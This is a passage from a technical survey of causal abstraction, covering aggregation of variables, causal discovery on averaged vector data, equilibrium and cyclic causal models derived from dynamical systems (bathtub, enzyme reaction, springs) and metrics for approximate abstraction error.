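Zhu and colleagues argue that using only unambiguous aggregates is infeasible in practice. If the retailer's revenue is the sum of price times quantity over 1,000 products, for example, then the total number of units sold has an unambiguous effect on revenue only if all 1,000 prices are equal. Small price differences produce only small errors, but exactly equal prices would be a coincidence.

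Alternatively, one can restrict the interventions, as Rubenstein and colleagues do. A total can then be a legitimate cause even if its components have different effects, as with diets that raise LDL and HDL in a fixed ratio. A single valve controlling both taps would work similarly, because the total would then determine how long each tap was open.

Both positions restrict which interventions are allowed, since a natural macro-intervention permits only one low-level distribution for each value of the total. Both also give up the idea that a total has an effect regardless of how people change it. They differ on how often such a restriction is realistic. It is realistic when one device or organisation controls how the total changes, as with the valve. It is much less realistic for road traffic, an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia. A strict speed limit reduces traffic on a road by sending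 drivers onto other roads, while better public transport reduces it without doing so. A planner comparing the two policies cannot exclude either from the allowed interventions.

Restricting the interventions is therefore enough to make a macro-model correct, but the model may not help with the question it was built to answer. If people will change the total in several ways, the modeller has to include the relevant components or state which policy the coefficient describes.

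### Learning causal graphs from averaged groups

Researchers often have no model to simplify and want to learn one from data. Constraint-based causal discovery does this by testing which variables are independent, unconditionally or given others, and finding the causal graphs compatible with the results. In climate science, neuroscience and economics, each quantity of interest may consist of many measurements, so researchers commonly average them first and then look for a graph among the averages.

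Averaging variables can hide their causal effects. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and normal with variance 1, and Y = X₁ − X₂ plus independent normal noise. X₁ and X₂ both affect Y, but their sum and average are independent of Y, so a test on the average would not detect either effect.

It can also add a false one. Take the chain X → Y → Z, where Y is the pair (Y₁, Y₂):

- X = E₀
- Y₁ = X + E₁
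- Y₂ = E₂
- Z = Y₁ + E₃

All the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. X and Z are independent given both components of Y, but they have a covariance of 1/3 given only Y₁ + Y₂, because the sum does not determine Y₁. An algorithm that uses the average of Y would therefore keep a direct connection between X and Z.

Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, compare averaging with two alternatives. One of their examples is whether sea surface temperatures across the Pacific influence air pressure over the Atlantic, where each variable is a grid of measurements. They consider three approaches:

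- The aggregation approach reduces each grid to an average or a similar summary, then searches for a graph.
- The component-wise approach treats every grid point as a variable, finds a graph among all of them, and combines the arrows between each pair of grids, for instance by majority vote.
- The vectorized approach treats each grid as one variable with many components and tests independence between whole grids.

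The component-wise approach keeps all the information, but it requires many tests, and early mistakes can affect later tests. With limited data, the arrows between two grids may not all point the same way, and it is unclear how large a majority should decide the direction. The approach also assumes that the relations within a grid suit the discovery algorithm, but neighbouring points may influence each other in cycles, share hidden causes or be nearly identical. When the algorithm does suit these relations, the fine-grained graph can reveal the direction of some arrows that the vectorized approach leaves undecided.

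The vectorized approach avoids assumptions about what happens inside each grid. Ninad and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, any discovery algorithm that works for ordinary variables also works for vectors, under the usual assumptions that there are no cycles among the vectors, no hidden common causes, and no independences other than those the graph implies. In practice, the approach is limited because conditional independence is hard to test between variables with many components. Their simulations illustrate how the approaches fail on data generated from causal models over vectors, the setting that the vectorized approach assumes.

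Many researchers aggregate anyway because of this difficulty, so Ninad and colleagues also propose ways to check an aggregation without experiments or knowledge of the true graph. They derive three scores for how well the independences among the aggregates match those among the original vectors, including when only some of the vectors are aggregated. Their procedure, Adag, adjusts the aggregation until a chosen score reaches the desired level, and it works with any constraint-based discovery algorithm. They test it on simulated data, including output from a simplified climate model with links between distant regions. Such a score can reveal that an average discards a relevant component, but it relies partly on the same difficult tests that researchers aggregate to avoid.

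Ninad and colleagues do not require the aggregates to form a causal model of their own. They use averages to learn about the underlying vectors, so even total cholesterol is acceptable if the question is only whether the pair (LDL, HDL) affects heart disease. They warn that anyone who then estimates the size of an effect should return to the vectors unless there is reason to think the abstraction is consistent. In the shop example, a discovery algorithm would correctly find that sales and revenue are connected, but one more sale could still raise revenue by anything from 1 to 3, depending on which product the customer bought.

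## Causal models of systems that have settled

An equilibrium model is a causal model of the states in which a dynamical system settles, with and without interventions. It leaves out how the system gets there, whereas aggregation leaves out the differences between variables. Equilibrium models suit systems that settle faster than anyone can measure them, and data that consist of snapshots taken after the system has settled. But holding one variable fixed may stop a system from settling, and the state it settles in may depend on where it started.

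### The equilibrium theorem

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an equilibrium model can be exact for linear systems that change in steps. Let X(t) be the list of the system's n variables at time t, with

X(t+1) = A X(t) + E

The entry Aᵢⱼ of the matrix A is the effect of variable j on variable i one step later. The noise E can have any distribution across systems, but within each system it stays constant over time. The allowed interventions hold some variables at chosen values at every step. The state map τ sends a whole history to its limit.

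The theorem requires A to be a contraction, which means that multiplying any vector by A reduces its length to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. If two runs of the same system start from different points, E is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract one run from the other, and the gap between them is multiplied by A at each step. The gap therefore shrinks toward zero, and every run converges to the same state X*, which satisfies X* = A X* + E.

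Row i of this equation contains Xᵢ* on both sides. Collecting those terms on the left and dividing by 1 − Aᵢᵢ gives the structural equation for the settled value Yᵢ:

Yᵢ = (Σ_{j≠i} AᵢⱼYⱼ + Eᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ)

Holding variable k at x replaces row k of the low-level equations, and do(Yₖ = x) replaces the equation for Yₖ in the settled model. Both leave the other equations unchanged. Intervening and then letting the system settle therefore gives the same equations as letting it settle and then intervening. The intervention map ω maps "hold Xₖ at x at every step" to do(Yₖ = x).

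For a numerical check, let E = (1, 1) and let A have rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5):

- X₁(t+1) = 0.5X₁(t) + 0.2X₂(t) + 1
- X₂(t+1) = 0.3X₁(t) + 0.5X₂(t) + 1

The settled model is Y₁ = 0.4Y₂ + 2 and Y₂ = 0.6Y₁ + 2, with the solution (3.68, 4.21) to two decimals. Holding X₁ at 0 in the low-level model gives X₂(t+1) = 0.5X₂(t) + 1, so X₂ falls from 4.21 to 3.11, 2.55, 2.28 and so on towards 2. In the settled model, do(Y₁ = 0) gives Y₂ = 0.6 × 0 + 2 = 2 at once.

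The coefficient of Y₁ in the equation for Y₂ is 0.6, although X₁ adds only 0.3 of its value to X₂ at each step. Half of each addition remains after one step, a quarter after two, and so on, which gives a total of 0.3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.6.

### Why a stable system can become unstable under intervention

The undisturbed system settles from every starting point if all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value. This condition is not enough for the theorem. Keep E = (1, 1), but let A have rows (1.2, −1) and (1, −0.8):

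- X₁(t+1) = 1.2X₁(t) − X₂(t) + 1
- X₂(t+1) = X₁(t) − 0.8X₂(t) + 1

Both eigenvalues are 0.2, and the system settles quickly at (1.25, 1.25). If someone then holds X₂ at 0, X₁ goes from 1.25 to 2.5, 4, 5.8 and 7.96, and keeps growing. On its own, X₁ would grow by 20% a step. Normally, a rise in X₁ also raises X₂, which pushes X₁ back down, but holding X₂ fixed removes this feedback. Even holding X₂ at 1.25, where it had settled, makes the system unstable, because any small disturbance to X₁ then grows.

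The formula for the settled model does not show this. It yields Y₁ = 5Y₂ − 5, which predicts Y₁ = −5 under do(Y₂ = 0). X₁ would stay at −5 if it started exactly there, but from any other starting value it moves away.

Whether the theorem excludes this case depends on how one measures length. Rubenstein and colleagues do not specify a measure, but their proof assumes that setting some coordinates of a vector to zero never makes it longer. Ordinary length has this property, but A is not a contraction under it, since A turns (1, 0) into (1.2, 1), which is longer. A is a contraction under some measures that lack the property. One can avoid the issue by checking that, for each set of variables an allowed intervention leaves free, every eigenvalue of the corresponding part of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

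In this example, the check fails only when X₂ is held and X₁ is free. If the only allowed interventions are to do nothing or to hold X₁, the settled model is exact. Under do(X₁ = 0), for instance, X₂ converges to 1/1.8 (about 0.56), which matches the equation for Y₂.

### What a causal cycle means

The settled models above are cyclic because Y₁ and Y₂ depend on each other, but the low-level models are acyclic. In them, X₁ at one step affects X₂ at the next, which affects X₁ at the step after that, and nothing affects an earlier step.

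People often read structural equations as a sequence of mechanisms in time order. This reading fails when two variables form a cycle, because neither can come first. Rubenstein and colleagues use the equilibrium theorem to give a different reading, in which an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ means that permanently holding Y₁ at a different value would change the value at which Y₂ settles. Y₁ and Y₂ can therefore each have an arrow to the other without any cause acting on its own past.

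On this reading, a brief change to X₁ does not count as an intervention on Y₁. In the first example, the system returns to (3.68, 4.21) after X₁ is set to 0 for a single step. The reading also assumes that the noise changes slowly enough for the system to settle between changes.

A cyclic model also does not determine the process behind it. The system X₁(t+1) = 0.4X₂(t) + 2, X₂(t+1) = 0.6X₁(t) + 2 has the same settled model as the first example, but in the long run its distance from the settled state falls by about half at each step, compared with about a quarter in the original. Working out how long an intervention takes to work therefore requires knowing the dynamics.

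### From differential equations to causal models

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show when the equilibria of a system of differential equations obey a structural causal model. They consider systems without noise, in which each variable follows an equation dXᵢ/dt = fᵢ, where fᵢ depends on the direct causes of Xᵢ and possibly on Xᵢ itself. An intervention holds a variable at a constant value ξ from time 0 onwards. One can picture this as adding a term κ(ξ − Xᵢ) to fᵢ, which pushes Xᵢ towards ξ, and letting κ grow without limit.

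At equilibrium every rate of change is zero, so 0 = fᵢ for each variable. Equations in this form don't show which variable each one belongs to, but an intervention on X₁ must replace the equation for X₁. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with its variable. With these labels, intervening and then setting the rates to zero gives the same equations as setting the rates to zero and then intervening.

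Turning the labelled equations into a structural causal model requires two stability conditions:

- A system is stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state.
- A system is structurally stable if, for each variable Xᵢ, it is stable whenever someone holds all the other direct causes of Xᵢ at constant values, whatever the values. The set of held variables may include others, but not Xᵢ.

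In a structurally stable system, Xᵢ settles at one value for each setting of its direct causes, and the structural equation for Xᵢ is the function from the causes to that value. Mooij and colleagues prove that if a system is structurally stable with and without an intervention, deriving the causal model and then intervening on it gives the same result as intervening on the system and then deriving the model. If the system is also stable under the intervention, its equilibrium is the only solution of the resulting model.

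The continuous version of the unstable example shows why the second condition is needed. The system dX₁/dt = 0.2X₁ − X₂ + 1, dX₂/dt = X₁ − 1.8X₂ + 1 is stable and settles at (1.25, 1.25). But with X₂ held fixed, X₁ has no stable value, so the system is not structurally stable.

A row of masses joined by springs meets both conditions if friction damps the motion and the outermost springs are attached to walls. Suppose the walls are at 0 and 9, and three identical springs join them to two masses at positions Q₁ and Q₂. Balancing the forces gives Q₁ = Q₂/2 and Q₂ = (Q₁ + 9)/2, so the masses come to rest at 3 and 6. If someone holds the second mass at 8, the first one settles at 4. The model is cyclic, and each arrow describes a change that anyone could make by hand. Mooij and colleagues treat each mass's position and momentum as a single variable, since nobody can hold a mass in place while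 its momentum is not zero. (For springs of different stiffness, the 2013 text prints the wrong denominator. It should be the sum of the stiffnesses of the two springs attached to the mass.)

The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey fails both conditions. With every rate constant set to 1, the prey population X₁ changes at the rate X₁(1 − X₂) and the predator population X₂ at the rate X₂(X₁ − 1). Setting both rates of change to zero gives an equilibrium at (1, 1), but populations that start elsewhere circle around it forever. If someone holds the predators at 2, the prey die out. At 0.5, the prey multiply without limit, and at exactly 1 they stay at whatever number they started with. A causal model built from the equilibrium equations would still have (1, 1) as a solution but would not represent the oscillation.

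### Interventions that vary in time

Some systems never settle because something keeps driving them, such as the daily light cycle or an alternating current. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to these systems by treating a variable's whole trajectory over time as its value. An intervention then forces a variable to follow a chosen trajectory, and holding the variable constant is the special case where that trajectory is flat. A structural equation maps the causes' trajectories to the effect's trajectory.

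Suppose that a room's temperature X and its heater's output u, both measured as deviations from their averages, satisfy dX/dt = u − X. If someone sets u to cos t, X approaches 0.71 cos(t − π/4) from every starting temperature. The temperature then has the same period as the output, but it swings less and lags by an eighth of a cycle. In general, setting u to a cos(wt) produces a temperature oscillation with amplitude a/√(1 + w²) that lags by the angle arctan w. This rule is the structural equation for the room under all heater outputs of this form.

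The modeller first chooses a set of trajectories to serve as both interventions and responses, such as all sums of cosines whose amplitudes have a finite total. The set must allow any trajectory for one variable to occur with any trajectory for another. The stability condition now requires that when all variables but one are forced along trajectories from the set, the remaining variable approaches a single trajectory in the set, regardless of where it started. The 2016 paper proves that the resulting dynamic structural causal model then gives the correct long-run behaviour for interventions on any group of variables, provided that the model has a unique solution under the intervention. If it has no solution or several, the system does not settle into a single pattern.

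The usual alternative is a dynamic Bayesian network, which divides time into short steps and models each step from the one before. It can represent the early phase of a response as well as the long run. But it only approximates a continuous system, and shorter steps require more computation. It also cannot represent an oscillation whose period equals the step length, because the variable has the same value at every step. A dynamic structural causal model is exact for the long run but covers only the chosen trajectories. Its equations are complicated even for two masses on springs, and Rubenstein and colleagues leave learning such models from data to future work.

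### Averages over time

Real noise seldom stays constant. If E changes from step to step, X(t) keeps fluctuating, but its average over a long period can still obey the settled equations. Janzing and colleagues studied this kind of coarse-graining over time in 2018. For the linear system at the start of this section, we can see why it works by averaging both sides of the equation over T steps. Let X̄ be the average of X(0) to X(T−1) and Ē the average noise. The left-hand side is the average of X(1) to X(T), which differs from X̄ only in its first and last terms. So

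X̄ = A X̄ + Ē − (X(T) − X(0))/T

If X stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/T as T grows, leaving the equation for the settled state with Ē in place of E. If the noise is independent from step to step, the spread of Ē also shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√T, so the last term eventually becomes negligible even compared with the noise.

An average over time is a macro-variable, so interventions on it can be ambiguous. In the first numerical example, suppose someone controls X₁ at every step and raises its average over ten steps by 1. The effect on the average of X₂ depends on the timing:

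| How X₁ changes | Rise in the average of X₂ |
|---|---|
| By 10 in the first step only | 0.60 |
| By 1 in every step | 0.48 |
| By 10 in the last step only | 0 |

A change in the last step has no effect because X₂ responds only after the period has ended. Over 1,000 steps, a steady rise of 1 gives 0.599, close to the 0.6 in the settled model. The column-sum theorem for averages also depends on each unit of X₁ adding the same total to later values of X₂ whenever it occurs, unless it comes so late that part of the effect falls outside the period.

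This argument relies on linearity. If X₂ responded to the square of X₁, ten units in one step would contribute 100 and one unit in each of ten steps would contribute only 10, however long the period. The average of X₁ would then be no better as a cause than total cholesterol.

### When the settled state depends on the starting point

Stability in the sense of Mooij and colleagues requires a system to forget where it started. Many chemical systems do not. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a reaction in which an enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product flows out in proportion to its concentration. With every rate constant set to 1, the concentrations obey

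- dS/dt = 1 − SE + C
- dE/dt = −SE + 2C
- dC/dt = SE − 2C
- dP/dt = C − P

The rates for E and C always add up to zero, because an enzyme molecule is either free or part of a complex. The total T = E + C therefore keeps its starting value. Setting all four rates to zero gives C = 1, P = 1 and SE = 2, which leaves infinitely many possibilities for S and E. The conservation law picks out one of them. If T = 2, the system settles at E = 1 and S = 2, and if T = 3, it settles at E = 2 and S = 1. (If T is 1 or less, there is too little enzyme to process the inflow, and the substrate accumulates forever.)

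Interventions change which quantities depend on the starting amounts:

| Intervention | Settled S | Settled E | Settled C and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/(T − 1) | T − 1 | 1 |
| Hold S at s | s | 2T/(2 + s) | sT/(2 + s) |
| Hold E at e | 2/e | e | 1 |

C does not normally depend on the starting amounts, but holding S fixed makes it depend on them. Holding E fixed removes S's dependence on the starting amounts, because it breaks the conservation law. Holding C at any value other than 1 prevents the system from settling, since S − E then changes at the constant rate 1 − C. Holding C at exactly 1 keeps S − E at its starting value, and this new conservation law determines where S and E settle.

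Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model over these four variables can reproduce all this behaviour. If someone holds E, C and P fixed, S settles at (1 + C)/E, so any correct model must have an equivalent structural equation for S. The same argument for the other variables gives E = 2C/S, C = SE/2 and P = C. None of these equations contains the starting amounts, so without interventions they allow every pair of values for S and E with SE = 2 and cannot determine which one occurs.

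The proof uses interventions that hold C. If nobody can hold the complex, an ordinary causal model over the other three variables does exist:

- S = 2/E
- E = 2T/(2 + S)
- P = SE/2

Here T serves as the noise, because it varies between systems but stays constant within each. These equations reproduce every row of the table.

To cover interventions on C as well, Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models. A structural equation applies unless someone intervenes on its own variable. A causal constraint instead comes with an explicit list of the interventions under which it applies. The enzyme reaction needs these constraints:

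- 1 − SE + C = 0, unless someone holds S
- SE = 2C, unless someone holds both E and C
- P = C, unless someone holds P
- E + C = T, unless someone holds E or C
- S − E keeps its starting value, if someone holds C but neither S nor E

The constraints have exactly one solution when the system settles and none when it does not. For instance, holding C at 2 leaves no solution, because the first constraint requires SE = 3 and the second requires SE = 4.

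Causal constraints can also express laws that no intervention breaks. For a gas in a fixed volume, pressure is proportional to temperature. A structural causal model has to include this law twice, once as the equation for pressure and once as the equation for temperature. Intervening on both variables removes both equations, so the model allows combinations that the law forbids. A causal constraint that applies under every intervention rules out these combinations. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock's constraint on total cholesterol is of the same kind.

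Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system of differential equations that has a unique solution over time under every intervention. The proof builds the model by recording where the system ends up for each set of variables held fixed. This model is correct but no simpler than a table of results, and a compact one requires finding the conservation laws. Causal constraints models had no graphical representation when Blom and colleagues introduced them, so one could not read independences or possible effects from a diagram.

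### The filling bathtub and the order of settling and intervening

The settled state of a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain does not depend on how full it was at the start, but a graph derived from its equilibrium equations can still give wrong predictions. The example comes from Iwasaki and Simon (1994), and *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) analyses it in detail.

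Let I be the inflow, K the size of the drain, O the outflow, P the water pressure at the drain and D the depth. The depth rises when I exceeds O. The pressure adjusts towards a level proportional to the depth, and the outflow adjusts towards a level proportional to K × P. If pressure and outflow adjust quickly compared with depth, the tub settles. With convenient units, the equilibrium equations are

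- I = O, from the equation for the change in depth
- P = D, from the equation for the change in pressure
- O = K × P, from the equation for the change in outflow

If I = 6 and K = 2, the outflow is 6 and the pressure and depth are both 3.

D does not appear in its own equation, so the tub is not structurally stable. If someone holds the inflow at 6 and the outflow at 4, the tub overflows, and if both are held at 6, the water stays at whatever depth it had. No ordinary structural equation gives D as a function of I and O. The equation D = D + I − O makes D a cause of itself, but it reduces to I = O.

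Herbert Simon's 1953 causal ordering algorithm repeatedly looks for the smallest set of equations that determines as many unknowns as it has equations, without requiring the modeller to choose an equation for each variable in advance. The values of I and K come from outside the system. I = O then determines O, O = K × P determines P, and P = D determines D. The causal order is therefore I → O → P → D, with another arrow from K to P.

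This order correctly predicts the effects of several changes. A wider drain lowers the pressure and the depth but leaves the settled outflow unchanged, because all the water that enters must still leave. Moving the tub to the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, changes P = D to P = D/6. The outflow stays at 6 and the pressure at 3, but the depth rises to 18.

The trouble starts when someone holds the depth at 5, for instance by adding water with a hose whenever the level drops. D comes last in the order, so the graph suggests that setting it affects nothing else. But greater depth means greater pressure, and the outflow rises too:

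| Procedure | O | P | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold the depth, then let the tub settle | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Let the tub settle, derive the graph, then set D in the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Denver Dash argued in 2005 that settling and intervening do not always commute, meaning that their order can change the result. The last two rows are an example. If the order mattered for the equilibrium equations themselves, no equilibrium model could be trusted to predict interventions on such a system.

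The equations do commute, however, if each keeps its label. I = O is the equation for D, because it came from the equation for the change in depth. Replacing it with D = 5 gives P = 5 and O = 10, as in the actual tub. The causal ordering discards this label and assigns P = D to D instead. Setting D in the graph therefore replaces P = D, which describes a tub where the pressure no longer depends on the depth. If we replace I = O first and then rerun the algorithm, the order becomes D → P → O, with K → O, and I has no arrows. Deleting arrows from the original graph cannot produce this one.

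Blom and colleagues deal with the problem by distinguishing two graphs. The causal ordering graph contains both variables and equations, and groups each variable with the equation that determines it. An intervention on such a group specifies both the variable and the equation it replaces, so its effect is unambiguous. The Markov ordering graph contains only the variables and shows which are independent given others. Blom and colleagues say that this is the graph Iwasaki and Simon called the causal graph, but that its arrows do not reliably show the effects of interventions. Iwasaki and Simon could use it to predict the effects of changing a mechanism because they assumed the modeller already knew which equation belonged to which variable.

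The distinction matters when learning causes from data on settled systems. Across many tubs whose taps and drains vary independently, the outflow is independent of the drain size, and the depth is independent of the inflow given the outflow. The Markov ordering graph implies both independences, while the cyclic graph of the tub's mechanisms implies neither. An algorithm that infers a graph from independence tests would therefore tend to recover the Markov ordering graph, in which depth has no effects. To predict what happens when someone uses the hose to hold the depth fixed, a researcher also needs to know that this overrides the balance between inflow and outflow but leaves the link between depth and pressure intact.

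## Measuring approximate agreement

Real systems rarely meet the conditions for exact agreement, such as equal column sums or noise that stays constant while a system settles. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) hold in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about every real gas but still helps people predict and control gases. They therefore measure how far apart the predictions of two models can be.

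### A distance between predictions

The modeller first chooses a distance d between high-level states to suit the application. For example, if a model predicts both height and gender, a researcher who cares only about height can give errors about gender no weight in d.

As before, M_low(u, i) is the low-level outcome in context u under intervention i, and c maps low-level contexts to high-level ones. The distance between the two models is

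min over c of max over u and i of d(τ(M_low(u, i)), M_high(c(u), ω(i)))

For each context and allowed intervention, this formula compares the high-level state reached by intervening and then mapping up with the one reached by mapping up and then intervening. The maximum is the largest disagreement between the two, and the minimum is taken over surjective functions c to make that disagreement as small as possible. If the result is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction. When α is 0, this is the exact τ-abstraction of Beckers and Halpern. The definition covers acyclic models with finitely many states, but the same formula works for continuous variables if a least upper bound replaces the maximum.

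Because c can be chosen freely, the measure can miss some of the high-level model's errors. Suppose a high-level model adds a noise term F to its prediction, and the result is always one unit too high. If F can take any value, c can map each low-level context to a value of F that is one unit lower, and the error disappears.

### Two taps of unequal strength

The column-sum theorem required every cause to add the same total to the effects. Suppose instead that two taps fill two tanks, and that the first tap delivers two litres a minute in total and the second three, so the column sums are 2 and 3. There is no noise, so each model has only one context, and every allowed intervention sets both taps.

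The macro-variables are the average opening time Ŵ and the average amount of water per tank Ẑ. If the taps are open for W₁ = w + d and W₂ = w − d minutes, then Ŵ = w and

Ẑ = (2(w + d) + 3(w − d))/2 = 2.5w − d/2

The macro-model Ẑ = 2.5Ŵ therefore errs by |d|/2. No other function of Ŵ has a smaller worst-case error. Replacing d with −d leaves Ŵ unchanged but changes Ẑ by |d|, so any single prediction is wrong by at least |d|/2 in one of the two cases.

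The worst error depends on the list of interventions. If the opening times never differ from their average by more than 0.2 minutes, the model is within 0.1 litres of the truth, but if d can be any number, the error has no limit.

Whether the error stays small also depends on the distance used to measure it. A tap cannot be open for a negative time, so |d| is at most w and the true value of Ẑ lies between 2w and 3w. The possible error in litres grows with w. But the prediction is never more than 25% above the true value or 17% below it, so the error on a logarithmic scale stays small however long the taps run.

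### Worst-case and average error

A single bizarre intervention can dominate a worst-case measure. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not superheat one corner and freeze the rest, although that could give the right average. Beckers and colleagues therefore define several probabilistic versions:

- The first averages the distance over contexts and then takes the worst intervention. It allows only functions c that turn the low-level noise distribution into the high-level one, so c can no longer hide a constant bias.
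- The second replaces the average distance with the probability that the distance is at least some threshold β, for people who mind only serious errors.
- The third adds an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. It averages over these ways as well as over contexts, and takes the worst case only over high-level interventions.

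Suppose that d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every value of w, ignoring the limit at zero minutes. The tap model's worst-case error is then infinite, but its average error is about 0.4 litres, and its error is at least one litre in under 5% of cases.

The two kinds of measure can also rank models differently. Let model A be Ẑ = 2.5Ŵ and model B be Ẑ = 2Ŵ. Nine times in ten, people set the average opening time to one minute by opening only the first tap for two minutes, and the true value of Ẑ is 2. One time in ten, they open only the second tap for two minutes, and the true value is 3.

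| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average error | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of an error of at least 0.75 | 0 | 0.1 |

Model B is the better choice when every litre of error costs money, but model A is better when tanks overflow if the prediction is a whole litre too low.

### Splitting an approximate abstraction into two steps

One can often understand an approximate abstraction as an approximation combined with an exact abstraction. To explain the ideal gas law, for instance, physicists first treat collisions between molecules as frictionless and elastic, which is an approximation, and then replace the molecules' kinetic energy with temperature, which is an abstraction.

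Combining an abstraction with an approximation always gives an approximate abstraction, but the order affects the error. If the abstraction comes first and the approximation then changes the high-level predictions by at most α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first and changes the low-level predictions by at most α, the total error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ multiplies the distance between the original and approximated outcomes. k can be large. For example, if the high-level variable records only whether a tank overflows, a low-level error of 0.01 litres can change its value from 0 to 1, which gives a factor of 100.

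Conversely, Beckers and colleagues ask whether every approximate abstraction splits into two such steps. When each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, there is always an altered low-level model that the high-level model abstracts exactly. In the taps example, one such model has each tap deliver 2.5 litres a minute.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the altered model only needs to have the same variables as the original and may behave very differently. The proof constructs the altered model by running the high-level model and choosing a low-level state that maps to the outcome. The existence of such a model is therefore not evidence that the high-level model is good.

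The opposite split, an exact abstraction followed by a high-level approximation, can fail even when the high-level variables are built from separate groups of low-level variables. For example, suppose each variable in the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ copies the one before it, and the high-level variables are Y₁ = (X₁, X₃) and Y₂ = X₂. Setting Y₁ changes Y₂ through X₁, and setting Y₂ changes Y₁ through X₃. An exact high-level model would therefore need a cycle, which the definition does not allow.

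### How errors add up

Modellers usually simplify in stages and compare each model only with the one before. They would like the total error to be no more than the sum of the errors at each stage, but whether this holds depends on the distance used to measure error.

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* gives a counterexample that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how one distribution differs from another. Two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, affect a temperature T that also runs from 1 to 100. The probability that T = n is proportional to

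- 1/n² if both are at 100
- 1/n³ if only the first is at 100
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting

One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further one removes that of the first. Setting both to 100 gives a divergence of 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between the original model and the final one. The original predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, compared with about 1% for the final model. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give about 1.2%.) In similar examples, each step's divergence can be arbitrarily small while the total is arbitrarily large.

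The paper instead uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions to sample from, the divergence is the information, in bits, that the sample gives about the result of the flip. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. With this distance, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the error across both steps is 0.37, which is less than the sum of 0.42.

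The proof that the combined error is at most the sum of the individual errors relies on two properties of the distance. First, it must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The KL divergence lacks this property. Second, mapping two distributions to a higher level must not increase the distance between them. Distances based on the size of an error can lack this property, which is why the factor k appeared above.

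The sum is only an upper limit, because errors can cancel. Averaging the taps gives model A, and then rounding 2.5 down to 2 gives model B. At an average of one minute, each step contributes an error of 0.5. These errors add up to 1 if people open only the second tap, and cancel completely if they open only the first.

Average errors need a further condition. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proves that they add up in the same way if the distance is total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) and the distributions over interventions match across levels. If a modeller tested the first step only with nearly equal opening times, its small average error is little evidence of how accurate a chain of models will be with very unequal ones.

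An additive bound lets a modeller reuse old experiments. Suppose experiments show that a reference model is within 0.1 of reality. If a simplification is within 0.2 of the reference model, then it is within 0.3 of reality for the same interventions and measurements.

### The price of not choosing a metric

The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't require the modeller to say how far apart two high-level states are. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* counts this as an advantage for two reasons. Modellers comparing candidate abstractions would otherwise have to rate the importance of variables they have only just invented, which is unnatural. And someone who knows the model's purpose well enough to choose a metric could test the model on that purpose directly.

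But a distance that ignores the size of errors treats two different certain outcomes as completely different, so when the truth is 2 litres, a prediction of 2.001 is as bad as a prediction of 200. In the table above, model A has a distance of 1, because 2.5 never occurs, and model B has a distance of 0.23.

The paper also mixes the outcomes of the different low-level ways of intervening before comparing them with the prediction, rather than after. Suppose model C predicts 2 litres with probability 0.9 and 3 litres with probability 0.1, whichever tap people open. Its prediction matches the mixture, so its distance is 0. But it is wrong by a litre in 18% of individual cases, so its average error under Beckers and colleagues' measure is 0.18, worse than model B's 0.1. Model B is therefore better for predicting what will happen next time, even though model C is better for predicting how often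 each outcome will occur.

Ambiguous interventions therefore do not always count as errors when mixing comes first. For example, Zhu and colleagues' natural macro-interventions make a model of totals correct by fixing the mixture.

### Inconsistency and information loss

All these measures assess whether the high-level model's predictions are correct, but not whether they are informative. A model with only one possible state can therefore have zero error, just as it can be exact. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, and for each of the two, τ maps "on" and "off" to the same value. The error is zero, but the high-level model gives no information about the lamp.

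Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, make the same point with models of smoking. An abstraction from a detailed model to one in which smoking affects health has an error of about 0.385, while an abstraction to a trivial model has an error of 0. They therefore define four measures, each of which compares two routes between the same start and end:

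| Measure | Start and end | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Low-level cause, high-level effect | Predict, then map up | Map up, then predict |
| Information loss | Low-level cause, low-level effect | Predict | Map up, predict, map down |
| Superresolution information loss | High-level cause, high-level effect | Predict | Map down, predict, map up |
| Superresolution inconsistency | High-level cause, low-level effect | Predict, then map down | Map down, then predict |

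Mapping down spreads each high-level value's probability evenly over the low-level states that share that value. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread may be physically meaningless.

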